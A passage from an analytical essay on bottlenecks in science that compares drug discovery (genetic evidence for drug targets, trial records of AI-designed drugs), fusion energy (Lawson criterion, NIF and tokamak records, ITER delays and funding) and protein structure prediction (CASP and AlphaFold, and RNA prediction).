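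Regulation and weak tests are also hard to separate. In *The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, 2025), Scannell points out that researchers in the 1950s to 1970s could move quickly from the laboratory to patients, and that "people are a pretty good model of people". Doctors found every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to patients and watching what happened. Stricter rules made trials more expensive and moved the most informative test, the one in patients, to the end of the process.

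### Drug targets with support from human genetics

Human genetics provides some evidence from outside the model. If people born with an altered version of a protein are more or less prone to a disease, that is a clue about what a drug acting on the protein would do, and it comes from people rather than mice. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) examined 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease, taken from a commercial database of drug programmes added since 2000. They found genetic evidence linking the target to the disease, or a very similar one, for 7.3% of the pairings.

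Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to the market. If one in ten programmes without support succeeds, about one in four with support would. The advantage was largest for evidence from single-gene diseases, at 3.7 times. It was also larger in phases II and III, which test whether a drug works, than in phase I, which mainly tests safety. This pattern would make sense if genetics improves the choice of target but does little for the chemistry.

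Cystic fibrosis shows how a strong genetic cause can make drug tests more predictive. A fault in one gene disrupts a channel that carries chloride out of cells. The company Vertex tested drugs on patients' cells to see whether they restored the flow of chloride. The same channel controls the salt in sweat, so a sweat test after a few days of treatment also measured whether the channel was working better, and it predicted whether patients' lungs would improve.

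Scientists found most of the genetic evidence behind the 2.6 figure after the drug programmes had begun, so the figure does not show what happens when companies choose targets because of genetic evidence. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, looked at later outcomes and found that single-gene evidence predicted them. It is still unclear whether weaker kinds of evidence do too.

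The size of the effect also depends on the trial data. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced the result with Minikel's data and got almost the same answer with different genetic evidence. When they used a broad pool of open trial records instead, the advantage shrank to about 1.5 times. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because the broader set of disease records raised the share of pairings that count as successes from 14% to 36%, and three times 36% is more than 100%. The pooled records are also less precise about which disease a drug was for. The true advantage is probably closer to the figure from the carefully checked data, but it is less certain than frequent citations of "2.6" imply.

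This is good evidence that better prediction raises the success rate, though it does not show that prediction got worse between 1950 and 2010. It also suggests that companies were slow to use a better test. Only 4.8% of the pairings then in human trials had genetic support, about the same share as among abandoned pairings. When genetic evidence inspired a drug programme, the first trial came on average 13 years after the discovery, and approval came after 21 years.

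### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI-designed drugs are a more recent test of this argument. Software can propose and rank far more molecules than chemists can make, which raises N, and it may also produce better molecules. Scannell and Singh warn that companies using AI with poor disease models will only produce false positives faster.

Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies that specialise in AI, counting results up to the end of 2023. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 75 of the companies' compounds had entered human trials since 2015. Of the 24 with phase I results, 21 had succeeded, a rate of about 87%. *Redefining drug discovery* puts the usual phase I rate at 40% to 65%. Of the ten with phase II results, four had succeeded, which is a typical rate. With only ten drugs, though, the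 true phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review, interprets this split as a sign that AI improves the molecules but does not yet tell researchers which proteins are worth targeting. Success in phase I depends mostly on the molecule, while success in phase II depends mostly on whether the biological idea was right. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a less flattering explanation for the phase I results from Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and on chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use "AI-discovered" loosely and that many of the results come from their own announcements.

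Newer figures show the same split. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a comparison by the research arm of IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data. Over the latest three years, small drug companies' programmes that used AI succeeded in phase I 75% of the time, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI. In phase II the two groups' success rates were about the same, and too few AI programmes had finished phase III to analyse. The sample was small here too, although IQVIA checked that each programme had used AI.

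Individual drugs have had mixed results. Rentosertib, which AI helped to design against a target that AI had also chosen, did well in a phase IIa trial of 71 patients with a lung-scarring disease at 21 sites in China, and the benefit grew with the dose. This is encouraging for the use of AI to choose targets, but the trial was too small to settle much. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion reported limited efficacy for its compound REC-994, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had little effect. Another early AI-designed compound, DSP-1181, was dropped by its developers despite a good safety record in phase I, as *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes.

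AI programmes have not failed more often in phase II so far, so the record does not support the strong form of the warning about false positives. They have also passed phase I more often. If Jayatunga's rates held, about 35% of AI-designed drugs would get through both phases, against 16% to 26% at the usual phase I rates. But the improvement is in the stage that depends least on disease models. Roland reports that success rates across the industry did not change in 2025. Development took longer, partly because the gaps between trials grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

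## Fusion energy: experiments that take decades to build

A drug company can run dozens of trials at once, but fusion researchers depend on a few large machines and have waited decades for the next one.

Fusion, which powers the sun, releases energy by joining two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one. Most researchers plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because this pair fuses at the lowest temperature. The nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, which takes a temperature of over 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from the nuclei, and it cools if it touches a wall.

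Researchers keep the plasma together in two main ways. Magnetic fields can hold a thin plasma for seconds or longer, most successfully in a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak. Alternatively, powerful lasers can crush a pellet of fuel so fast that it burns before it flies apart.

### What the plasma has to do

In 1955 the British scientist John Lawson worked out the conditions under which a plasma gives back more energy than it takes in. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, go through his argument step by step.

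A fifth of the energy from each reaction goes to a helium nucleus, which magnetic fields can trap, so its energy keeps the plasma hot. The rest goes to a neutron, which escapes. The plasma also loses energy as radiation. Both the heating and the radiation rise with the square of the density, so which is larger depends only on temperature. Below about 50 million degrees the radiation is larger, however well the magnets confine the plasma.

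Heat leaks out as well. The energy confinement time, τ, is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which it escapes. Balancing gains against losses gives the triple product (density n, times temperature T, times τ) that a plasma needs for an energy gain of Q:

**nTτ = 3T² ÷ [(0.2 + 1/Q) × F − B]**

F is the fusion power and B the radiated power from a cubic metre of plasma, each divided by the density squared. The 0.2 is the share of fusion energy that stays in the plasma. At a temperature of 20 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or about 230 million degrees, a gain of 1 requires a triple product of about 0.5 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, a gain of 10 requires 2.2 × 10²¹, and a plasma that needs no outside heating requires 3.4 × 10²¹. Going from a gain of 1 to 10 takes about four times the triple product, but going from 10 to no outside heating takes only about half as much again, because the helium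 nuclei supply a growing share of the heating. Real plasmas have cool edges and impurities, so they need roughly twice the ideal figure to reach a gain of 1.

Density and confinement time can substitute for each other, but neither can make up for too low a temperature. A tokamak holds a near-vacuum for up to about a second, while a pellet compressed by lasers reaches enormous density for a ten-billionth of a second.

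### Gain in an experiment and gain in a power station

Scientific gain is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the fuel or, for lasers, to the target. A power station needs engineering gain, which is harder to achieve. This is the electricity the station sells divided by the electricity it uses to run itself, so it accounts for every loss in powering the lasers or magnets and in turning heat into electricity.

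The highest scientific gain so far came in April 2025 at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California. The lasers delivered 2.1 megajoules and the fuel released 8.6, a gain of 4.13. The energy released would bring about 25 litres of cold water to the boil.

Suppose a power station's laser turned 10% of its electricity into light, and its turbines turned 40% of the heat into electricity. Each megajoule of laser light would take ten megajoules of electricity. At NIF's gain, the station would generate about 1.7 megajoules in return, a sixth of what the laser used. At a gain of 25, it would generate just enough to power the laser. At a gain of 100, it would generate 40 megajoules, use ten for the laser and have 30 left to sell. Wurzel and Hsu think practical power probably needs a scientific gain of about 100 with lasers and about 20 with magnets.

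A laser fusion plant with a gain of 100 would need to fire about 12 two-megajoule pulses a second to match a large power station. NIF passed a gain of 1 eight times in the 28 months to April 2025.

### Fast progress, then a plateau

Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, bring together the published results of decades of experiments. These are some of the tokamak figures, with two machines that do not run yet:

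| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT, US | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, US | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET, UK | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR, US | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2021 | JET, UK | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 2027 (projected) | SPARC, US | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER, France | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

Between 1969 and 1995 the record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling about every 20 months, faster than the number of transistors on a chip grew. In *How long is the fuse on fusion?*, Dylla (2012) recalls that when he arrived in 1975 at the Princeton laboratory that ran TFTR, its plasmas released about a trillionth of the energy used to heat them, and that by 1995 this ratio had improved by a factor of 100 billion.

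No tokamak has beaten the 1995 triple product record. The highest scientific gain in a tokamak dates from 1997, when JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.63. JET's triple product was lower than that of TFTR, whose record shot had a gain of 0.16. TFTR's plasma was hotter than 40 keV, well above the range in which a higher triple product reliably brings a higher gain.

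The plateau somewhat exaggerates the stall, because researchers turned to other goals. JET's campaigns in 2021 and 2023 used longer pulses to prepare for ITER. They set records for the total energy from one shot, 59 and then 69 megajoules, at gains of 0.33 and 0.37. In January 2025 Chinese researchers kept a plasma at 100 million degrees for 1,066 seconds, according to Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use*. A power station needs long pulses, but the triple product does not measure pulse length. Still, nobody has yet shown in a tokamak that fusion can supply most of the plasma's heat, and doing so will require a better machine than those of the 1990s.

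NIF's gain, by contrast, rose from about 0.01 in 2013 to 0.09 in February 2021, 0.69 that August, 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in 2025. The laser energy rose only from about 1.8 megajoules to 2.1, so nearly all of the improvement came from what researchers did with the laser and its targets. Gain jumped in 2021 because the fuel began to heat itself. A shot in 2017 had a slightly higher triple product than the one in August 2021 but released only a twenty-fifth of the energy, because its temperature was 4.5 keV instead of 10.9.

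### Money and the 1976 plan

Many fusion scientists say that governments never gave them the funding they asked for. Their main evidence is a plan that the US energy research agency published in 1976. As Dean (2004) summarises it in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, a demonstration power station could be supplying the grid by 2000 if the government built a series of test machines on time. Congress wrote the goal into law in 1980, in an act that called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort. The energy crisis was ending, and the government never carried out the act.

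Dean plots the plan's "aggressive" funding scenario against the actual budget, and the two diverge almost immediately. In 1990 an official panel recommended raising the magnetic fusion budget from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997. Dylla puts the Department of Energy's total spending on fusion up to 1997 at $8 billion over 45 years. In 1979 officials had estimated that showing fusion was commercially practical would take about $18 billion.

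That estimate comes from *Fusion* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, which also weakens the story somewhat. Funding had risen from about $75 million in 1973 to about $500 million in 1979, roughly fourfold after inflation. Yet with budgets near their peak, officials expected significant commercial power only between 2025 and 2050. The two forecasts are consistent, because the officials allowed at least two decades between the first commercial demonstrations and a real contribution to the energy supply. So even with all the money they wanted, the optimists of the 1970s would not have expected fusion to supply significant power until about now.

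The auditors also pointed out that earlier predictions had been too optimistic. In the 1950s researchers thought they could have a demonstration reactor within ten years. Dean, who ran Fusion Power Associates, a group that promotes fusion, believes magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the government had built a compact machine proposed around 1990, though nobody can check that. The funding shortfall is well documented, but the claim that full funding would have produced a power station depends on forecasts from people whose earlier forecasts had failed.

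### One machine at a time

The triple product kept rising for 15 years after US budgets began to shrink, because governments had started TFTR, JET and Japan's JT-60 in the mid-1970s and these machines produced their best results in the 1990s. It then plateaued because nobody had begun successors in the 1980s. Dean notes that the US never built a major successor to TFTR, which it shut down in 1997.

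The successor was supposed to be ITER, an international tokamak in southern France whose design grew out of a 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that construction began in 2010 with first plasma planned for 2018, and that the project later moved that date to 2025 and adopted a new plan in 2024. Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026) reports that research will now start in 2034 and that experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel ITER was designed to burn, will start in 2039, 54 years after the summit.

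Much of the latest delay came from cracked cooling pipes, not plasma physics. Tests in late 2021 found a leak in the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the magnets. Stress from bending and welding had combined with chlorine left over from silver-plating to crack the shield's pipes, as Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* explains. Engineers decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe, and in 2023 they lifted out a 1,100-tonne section they had already installed. Sözcü puts the added cost at about €5 billion. Assembly has gone better since, and in November 2026 workers lowered the seventh of nine sections into place, about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule.

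ITER should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a scientific gain of 10. It will not generate electricity, and it may draw another 300 megawatts from the grid for its other systems. Even a turbine that turned 40% of all its heat into electricity would generate only about 220 megawatts, less than the machine would use.

Money does not fully explain the delay. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) puts ITER's cost at €22 billion, and the project is still late. The partners also divided the manufacturing among themselves. Europe and South Korea each make some of the vacuum vessel's nine steel sectors, and in 2016 one handed two of its sectors to the other. Because the world's tokamak researchers were waiting for one machine, a fault in one set of pipes delayed their next big test.

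### Problems outside the plasma

Wurzel and Hsu warn that energy gain is only one of several equally important hurdles. The neutrons that carry four-fifths of the energy also damage the materials they hit, so a reactor's walls must survive years of bombardment and still be easy to repair. The magnets must stay extremely cold a few feet from a plasma hotter than the centre of the sun.

Fuel is another difficulty because tritium is radioactive and decays within decades, so almost none occurs naturally. A station producing 1,000 megawatts of fusion heat all year would burn about 56 kilograms of it, while a 400-second ITER pulse will burn about a third of a gram. Designers plan to surround the plasma with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons escape, so the blanket must also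 multiply neutrons to replace all the tritium burned.

The budget cuts hurt research on these problems most. A panel advising President Clinton complained in 1997 that the budget was too small to allow significant US work with other countries on better reactor materials. By 2004 Dean described the engineering side of the US programme as a skeleton of its former self.

Engineering problems are a strong reason to expect a long wait for a power station, but they don't explain the plateau in the triple product well, because it measures only the plasma. Researchers could have improved on TFTR's plasma without solving the tritium problem, since they can buy tritium for an experiment. The engineering difficulties of building ITER, however, did hold the record back.

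### How much anyone wanted it

Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, argues that for decades governments funded fusion at a "sub-critical level", and that budgets roughly followed the price of oil, sometimes with a lag. He directs Columbia University's Fusion Research Center, so he too has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the budget changes fits his argument. Funding surged after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and fell when oil became cheap again. In 1999 the White House official in charge of the fusion budget told researchers that his office regarded fusion as a science programme, to be judged on scientific excellence, not as an energy technology.

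The contrast with NIF also supports the argument. The US weapons programme paid for laser fusion regardless of the price of oil, because the research helps it understand nuclear weapons. Dean observes that laser fusion did considerably better than magnetic fusion after 1980 and got many new facilities.

Weak demand, too little money and missing machines are therefore mostly one explanation. When energy was cheap, governments had little reason to pay for the next machine, and without it researchers could not answer the next question by experiment. After about 1997, validation, in the sense used in earlier sections, was probably the main limit on tokamak progress. Physicists could study ITER's plasma only by proxy, in simulations and on smaller machines, because no existing machine could produce a plasma that mostly heats itself.

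### Was the field short of able physicists?

There is little direct evidence of a shortage of talent. In 2001 the US National Research Council reviewed the science in the magnetic fusion programme and concluded that its quality was "easily on a par" with that of other leading areas of physical science. The reviewers were fellow scientists, chaired by a plasma physicist, and they did not assess the engineering. Still, their conclusion suggests that fusion had not become a refuge for weak researchers.

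The field also had plenty of concepts. According to Dean, researchers had proposed rough versions of many, if not most, of the basic approaches to fusion by the end of the 1950s.

The number of fusion researchers is harder to judge. More than 300 physicists from the US and eleven other countries attended a two-week planning meeting in Colorado in 1999, but that is only a minimum for the size of the field. Effort measured in effective researchers probably more than tripled between 1973 and 1979 because spending rose much faster than wages, though much of that money went on machines. Paz-Soldan now lists training a larger workforce among the conditions for success, so the field may face a shortage even if it had none before.

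In 1999, an advisory panel to the energy secretary said that the date of success in fusion would depend partly on the creativity of scientists and engineers, along with management, funding and international cooperation.

NIF is the best evidence for that view. Its researchers raised the gain about 500-fold in 12 years with nearly the same laser, which they could fire again after each failure. But they badly misjudged the difficulty at the start. Dean wrote in 2004 that NIF aimed to ignite a pellet around 2010, and in 2013 the gain was still around 0.01. Better theorists might have foreseen some of the difficulty and saved years. Skill seems to have helped in fusion wherever researchers had a machine to use it on. After the 1990s, better tokamak physicists would have helped most by finding a way to do the next experiment with a smaller, cheaper machine.

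### Private money and stronger magnets

The pressure a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of its strength, and fusion power rises with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field can therefore allow up to 16 times the power from the same volume. High-temperature superconductors, which physicists at IBM discovered in 1986, can carry large currents in much stronger fields than older superconductors. Manufacturers have since learned to make them into long tapes that can be wound into magnets.

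Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company founded in 2018, is building a tokamak called SPARC with this tape. SPARC should reach nearly the same triple product as ITER, with four times the density and about a fifth of the confinement time (0.77 seconds against 3.7). Because it doesn't have to hold its heat as long, it can be much smaller.

Private investment in fusion also grew, from a total of about $1 billion by 2020 to $7 billion by 2024, according to a chart that Paz-Soldan reproduces. CFS alone has raised $4 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan's Fujikura* (2026). In September 2026 the company said that SPARC was nearly complete and would switch on in 2027, about nine years after the company was founded. ITER will have taken 24 years from the start of construction. SPARC has also slipped from its original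 dates, but this is decent evidence that a new component and a willing investor can shorten the wait for a machine.

So far the new money has bought construction, and no record plasmas. The companies' plasma results in Wurzel and Hsu's update, all from peer-reviewed papers, are far below TFTR's:

| Company and machine | Year | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Fraction of TFTR's record |
|---|---|---|---|
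| Tokamak Energy, ST40 | 2022 | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1/125 |
| Zap Energy, FuZE | 2022 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1/660 |
| TAE Technologies, C-2W | 2021 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1/3,400 |
| General Fusion, PI3 | 2021 | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1/4,200 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the machines are small and most of the companies chose less proven designs that they hope will make cheaper power stations. Zap's figure also depends on an assumed confinement time.

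General Fusion tried to heat a plasma by compressing it. In its best experiment, it used explosives to raise the plasma's density almost 200-fold, but the temperature of the nuclei rose by only 5%. The compression took 139 millionths of a second, while the electrons lost their heat in about 50 millionths, so the heat escaped as fast as the compression supplied it.

*CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* (Proctor, 2026) reported that CFS had announced five peer-reviewed papers in June 2026 on the physics of ARC, its planned power station in Virginia. Despite the word "validating" in the headline, the papers are design studies for a machine that has not been built. The company expects to connect ARC to the grid in the early 2030s and has already ordered superconducting tape for it. China has a similar timetable for BEST, a tokamak that should be complete by the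 end of 2027 and demonstrate fusion electricity around 2030, according to the state-run Global Times.

In August 2026, CFS's blog still listed NIF as the only machine to have achieved net fusion energy. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, promised that SPARC would be next. If SPARC passes a gain of 1 soon after it starts, the long plateau will look mostly like a wait for the right machine. If the plasma behaves worse than calculated, physicists will have learned that there was also a gap in their understanding. Neither result would settle whether a reactor can make its own tritium fuel, because SPARC has no lithium blanket for doing so.

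## Protein structure prediction before and after AlphaFold

Researchers who predict the shapes of proteins have always been able to check their predictions against thousands of shapes that other scientists have measured, while fusion physicists have waited decades for a machine that could test their next idea. Yet protein researchers made almost no progress for about ten years. Then a small team from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered the field, and within two years most of its rivals agreed that it had solved the central problem.

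### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, folds to form a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, and the oxygen binds to the iron. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. To measure the shape, they usually have to purify the protein, grow it into a crystal and work out where the atoms are from how the crystal scatters X-rays.

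Determining one protein's structure by experiment took months to years of work, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). By then, experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that only 35% of human proteins matched an entry in the public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and that many entries covered just part of the protein. Predicting the structure directly from the sequence would fill the gap, and scientists had been trying to do so for more than 50 years.

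### A blind test every two years

Since 1994 the field has measured its progress in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Experimenters who are about to publish a structure first share the protein's sequence. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, groups have about three weeks to submit predictions, which independent assessors then compare with the measured structure. Some targets resemble a protein already in the archive, which predictors can use as a template, but the hardest have no detectable relative there.

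The main score is GDT_TS, the "global distance test total score". Assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and calculate the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who competed in the contest, gives a rough guide to the scores in his blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random guesses score about 20, predictions with the right overall layout about 50, and those with an accurate layout about 70. Predictions that score above 90 also get the details right.

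Few fields have a test as good as CASP. Nobody can tune a method to the answers, because they have not been published yet. The test is also easy to run at scale. In 2024 more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models for more than 150 targets, according to CASP (2026). Assessors compare each prediction with the structure itself, whereas a drug company mostly compares its laboratory results with those of the next proxy test. Researchers can also measure the predictive validity of a method's confidence. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's second system, estimates how accurate each of its predictions is, and Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between these estimates and the true accuracy for 10,795 protein chains.

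But the measured structures are also stand-ins for the proteins in a cell, because most come from crystals. The score averages over the whole chain, so a high score can hide an error in the small pocket where a drug would bind. The contest also slowed the field in one respect, because groups kept their methods secret until the results came out. In an earlier post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi complained that the field effectively shared its discoveries only once every two years.

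### Ten flat years and two jumps

| Contest | Best result |
|---|---|
| About 2002 to 2012 | Almost no progress on the hardest targets |
| 2014 | Slight improvement |
| 2016 | Average score of about 40 on the hardest targets |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | Average score of about 58 on the hardest targets |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | Median score of 92.4 on all targets |

The figures for 2016 and 2018 are approximate and come from *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, a blog post by automatic-ally (2018) that discusses AlQuraishi's post.

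Predictions improved somewhat during the slow years. After the 2006 contest, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) reported in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that predictions had begun to improve on the best single template and that automatic programs were catching up with human experts. But most of the gains were on proteins with known relatives.

AlQuraishi estimated that the first AlphaFold improved on the previous best by about 1.8 times the usual improvement between recent contests. The runner-up's improvement was almost exactly the usual size. He guessed that the field would reach a median score of 70 to 90 by 2022 but would not get the details right for most proteins until the late 2020s.

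DeepMind did it in 2020. The new measure in the table's last row makes the jump look somewhat larger than it was, since it includes easier targets, but AlphaFold 2 also beat the other methods in that contest by a wide margin. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. It gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, and the organisers judged that year's targets harder than those of the previous few contests. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those proteins were parts of larger complexes, which the system did not model, and the other two may have had no fixed shape.

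### What the advance needed

DeepMind trained its network on structures that thousands of laboratories had deposited in the Protein Data Bank over decades. Jumper and colleagues report that the network reaches high accuracy with this data alone. They improved it further by having a trained network predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences, then training a new network on its highest-confidence predictions together with the measured structures. The archive was essential, but it explains little about the timing of the advance. In 2018 AlQuraishi pointed out that new structures were not appearing at an increasing rate, so waiting for more of them would not help.

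Sequence data did grow explosively from the early 2000s. Sequences help predict structure because if two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often has to be matched by a mutation in the other, or the protein stops working. Researchers line up the same protein from thousands of species and look for positions that change together, which are probably close in space. According to the review *Starting at Go*, researchers turned to this and other statistical methods around 2010, as it became clear that simulating the physics directly would not be accurate enough without a revolution in computing. AlQuraishi credits the method, called co-evolution, with ending the stagnation. At first, groups used it only to predict whether two amino acids were in contact. In 2016, Jinbo Xu's group showed that deep neural networks could extract far more from the same data.

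The first AlphaFold also used co-evolution, but it predicted the distance between each pair of amino acids, with a probability for each possible distance. The team turned these probabilities into a smooth function that was lowest where the distances fitted best, then adjusted the chain step by step to minimize it. The team had planned to use more complicated folding methods, and discovered only halfway through the contest that this simple one worked just as well. AlQuraishi attributes about half of the 2018 improvement to these ideas and half to the engineering of the network.

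AlphaFold 2 was a completely new design. Its network keeps two tables, one of the related sequences and one with an entry for each pair of positions in the protein. It updates them in 48 rounds, using each to revise the other. The network uses attention to learn which entries to consult when it updates another. If position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network updates each pair by looking at the triangles that pair forms with other positions. A final stage moves and turns each amino acid into place, and the network then runs again several times, starting from its own output. The network learns all these steps together, so training can use errors in the final structure to correct even the earliest step.

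Training used about 128 of Google's AI chips for several weeks. AlQuraishi called this a lot by academic standards, though unsurprising for such a problem. He was more puzzled by the computing needed for a prediction, which took between 5 and 40 graphics processors for hours or days. He later co-founded OpenFold, an academic project to build an open version of the system. It needed millions of dollars' worth of computing, which drug companies paid for, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* (2026).

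DeepMind's team worked very differently from a university group. In 2018 about ten researchers, mostly machine learning specialists, beat dozens of academic groups with perhaps a few hundred people in total. DeepMind's staff were experienced professionals with little administrative work, while students and postdocs stay only temporarily in university laboratories. Academic careers also depend on individual credit, but the summary DeepMind submitted in 2020 listed 18 joint first authors. AlQuraishi adds that universities employed almost no software engineers, whom industrial laboratories treat as essential.

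### Was it the people or the inputs?

One reading of this history is that the field was waiting for data and methods. Able people worked on the problem throughout the flat years and got almost nowhere, and progress resumed when they could use co-evolution. Several groups were close to the same ideas. A few weeks before the 2018 results, Xu published a method that predicted distances, apparently without knowing that DeepMind was doing the same. AlQuraishi thinks Xu's group and Yang Zhang's, which came second, knew enough between them to build something that might have rivalled the first AlphaFold, but they were competitors and did not combine their work.

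But the data cannot explain why DeepMind's team did so much better than the rest in 2020. Its rivals had the same archive, and its sequence data gave it at most a partial advantage. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist in Seoul, had suggested that DeepMind use a very large collection of protein sequences from environmental samples. Yet AlphaFold 2 did almost as well on proteins with few known relatives, where a larger collection would presumably have helped most. AlQuraishi's explanation starts with the people, who he writes were not "substitutable", and he adds that a different team, even at DeepMind, would probably have had a different result.

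He was well placed to judge, and as a beaten competitor he had no obvious reason to flatter the DeepMind team, but nobody has tested his claim. The team had unusual skills, but it also had more computing power, more engineers and daily contact between its members. Separating the effects of these advantages would require giving an equally talented academic group the same organisation and budget, or scattering the DeepMind team across universities.

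DeepMind's overall effect is easier to estimate. The runner-up in 2020 had reached roughly the level AlQuraishi had expected of the leaders in 2022, so his forecast for the rest of the field was, if anything, slightly pessimistic. If the field would otherwise have needed until the late 2020s to get the details right, DeepMind saved it five to ten years.

That is a large effect for a few dozen people at most, and it is some of the better evidence that who does the research can matter a great deal. The newcomers brought a different skill, machine learning, to a problem that had recently become suited to it, so their success doesn't show that the academics were less able. The same team could hardly have succeeded in 2005, when there were far fewer sequences and nobody knew how to train such networks. The main limit on progress probably changed from information to skill and organisation at some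 point in the 2010s.

The quality of the test also helped. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has said the company likes well-defined problems with clear measures of success, and AlQuraishi notes that such problems almost never arise in science. AlQuraishi thinks focused teams are very good at answering questions but much less useful for asking them, which is the interesting part in most of biology.

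### RNA, with the same methods and less data

RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, also folds into complicated shapes, but the archive contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. RNA therefore offers a rough check on how much the data mattered. When CASP added RNA in 2022, two years after AlphaFold 2, deep-learning programs did worse than human experts.

The 2024 contest, with 65 groups and 42 targets that included RNA or DNA, went little better. Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025) call the results "generally poor" in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*. They scored models with the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.45 as an acceptable fold. At least one group reached that level on 21 of 36 single-molecule targets, but 19 of those 21 resembled a structure already in the archive. After accounting for the available templates, they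 found no notable improvement over earlier blind tests, despite the arrival of AlphaFold 3, a 2024 version that also handles RNA. Many teams beat AlphaFold 3.

One success suggests that data is a large part of the explanation. Several groups predicted the overall fold of an RNA called OLE reasonably well. It had no useful template, but researchers could align many related sequences. Groups also tended to do better on the other targets without templates when there were more related sequences.

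Skill still made a difference. All the top groups used human experts, and the best of them, Vfold, stood out most on molecules with few known relatives. For some of these molecules, the literature contained useful experimental results that an automatic search would have missed. But expert judgement improved the models only from bad to somewhat better, and no group's model of a natural RNA with a previously unseen structure scored above 0.8.

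The comparison is imperfect because RNA may also be harder to predict from the same amount of data. Some of the contacts that hold an RNA in shape leave little or no trace in related sequences, so even a huge collection of sequences might not reveal them. Part of the gap also comes from differences in method. For example, the human experts looked for RNA templates, which AlphaFold 3 does not do.

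Miao (2026) reports in *RNA Puzzles*, a talk on another blind test, that recent programs still get the overall shape of RNA molecules wrong and that AlphaFold 3 is "not much better". CASP made RNA a priority in 2026 and had released 35 RNA targets by June. The first results came at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several protein categories by running several prediction programs and choosing among their outputs. The team also led the automatic entries for complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA. These rankings only compare the entrants with one another, so they don't show whether RNA prediction has improved.

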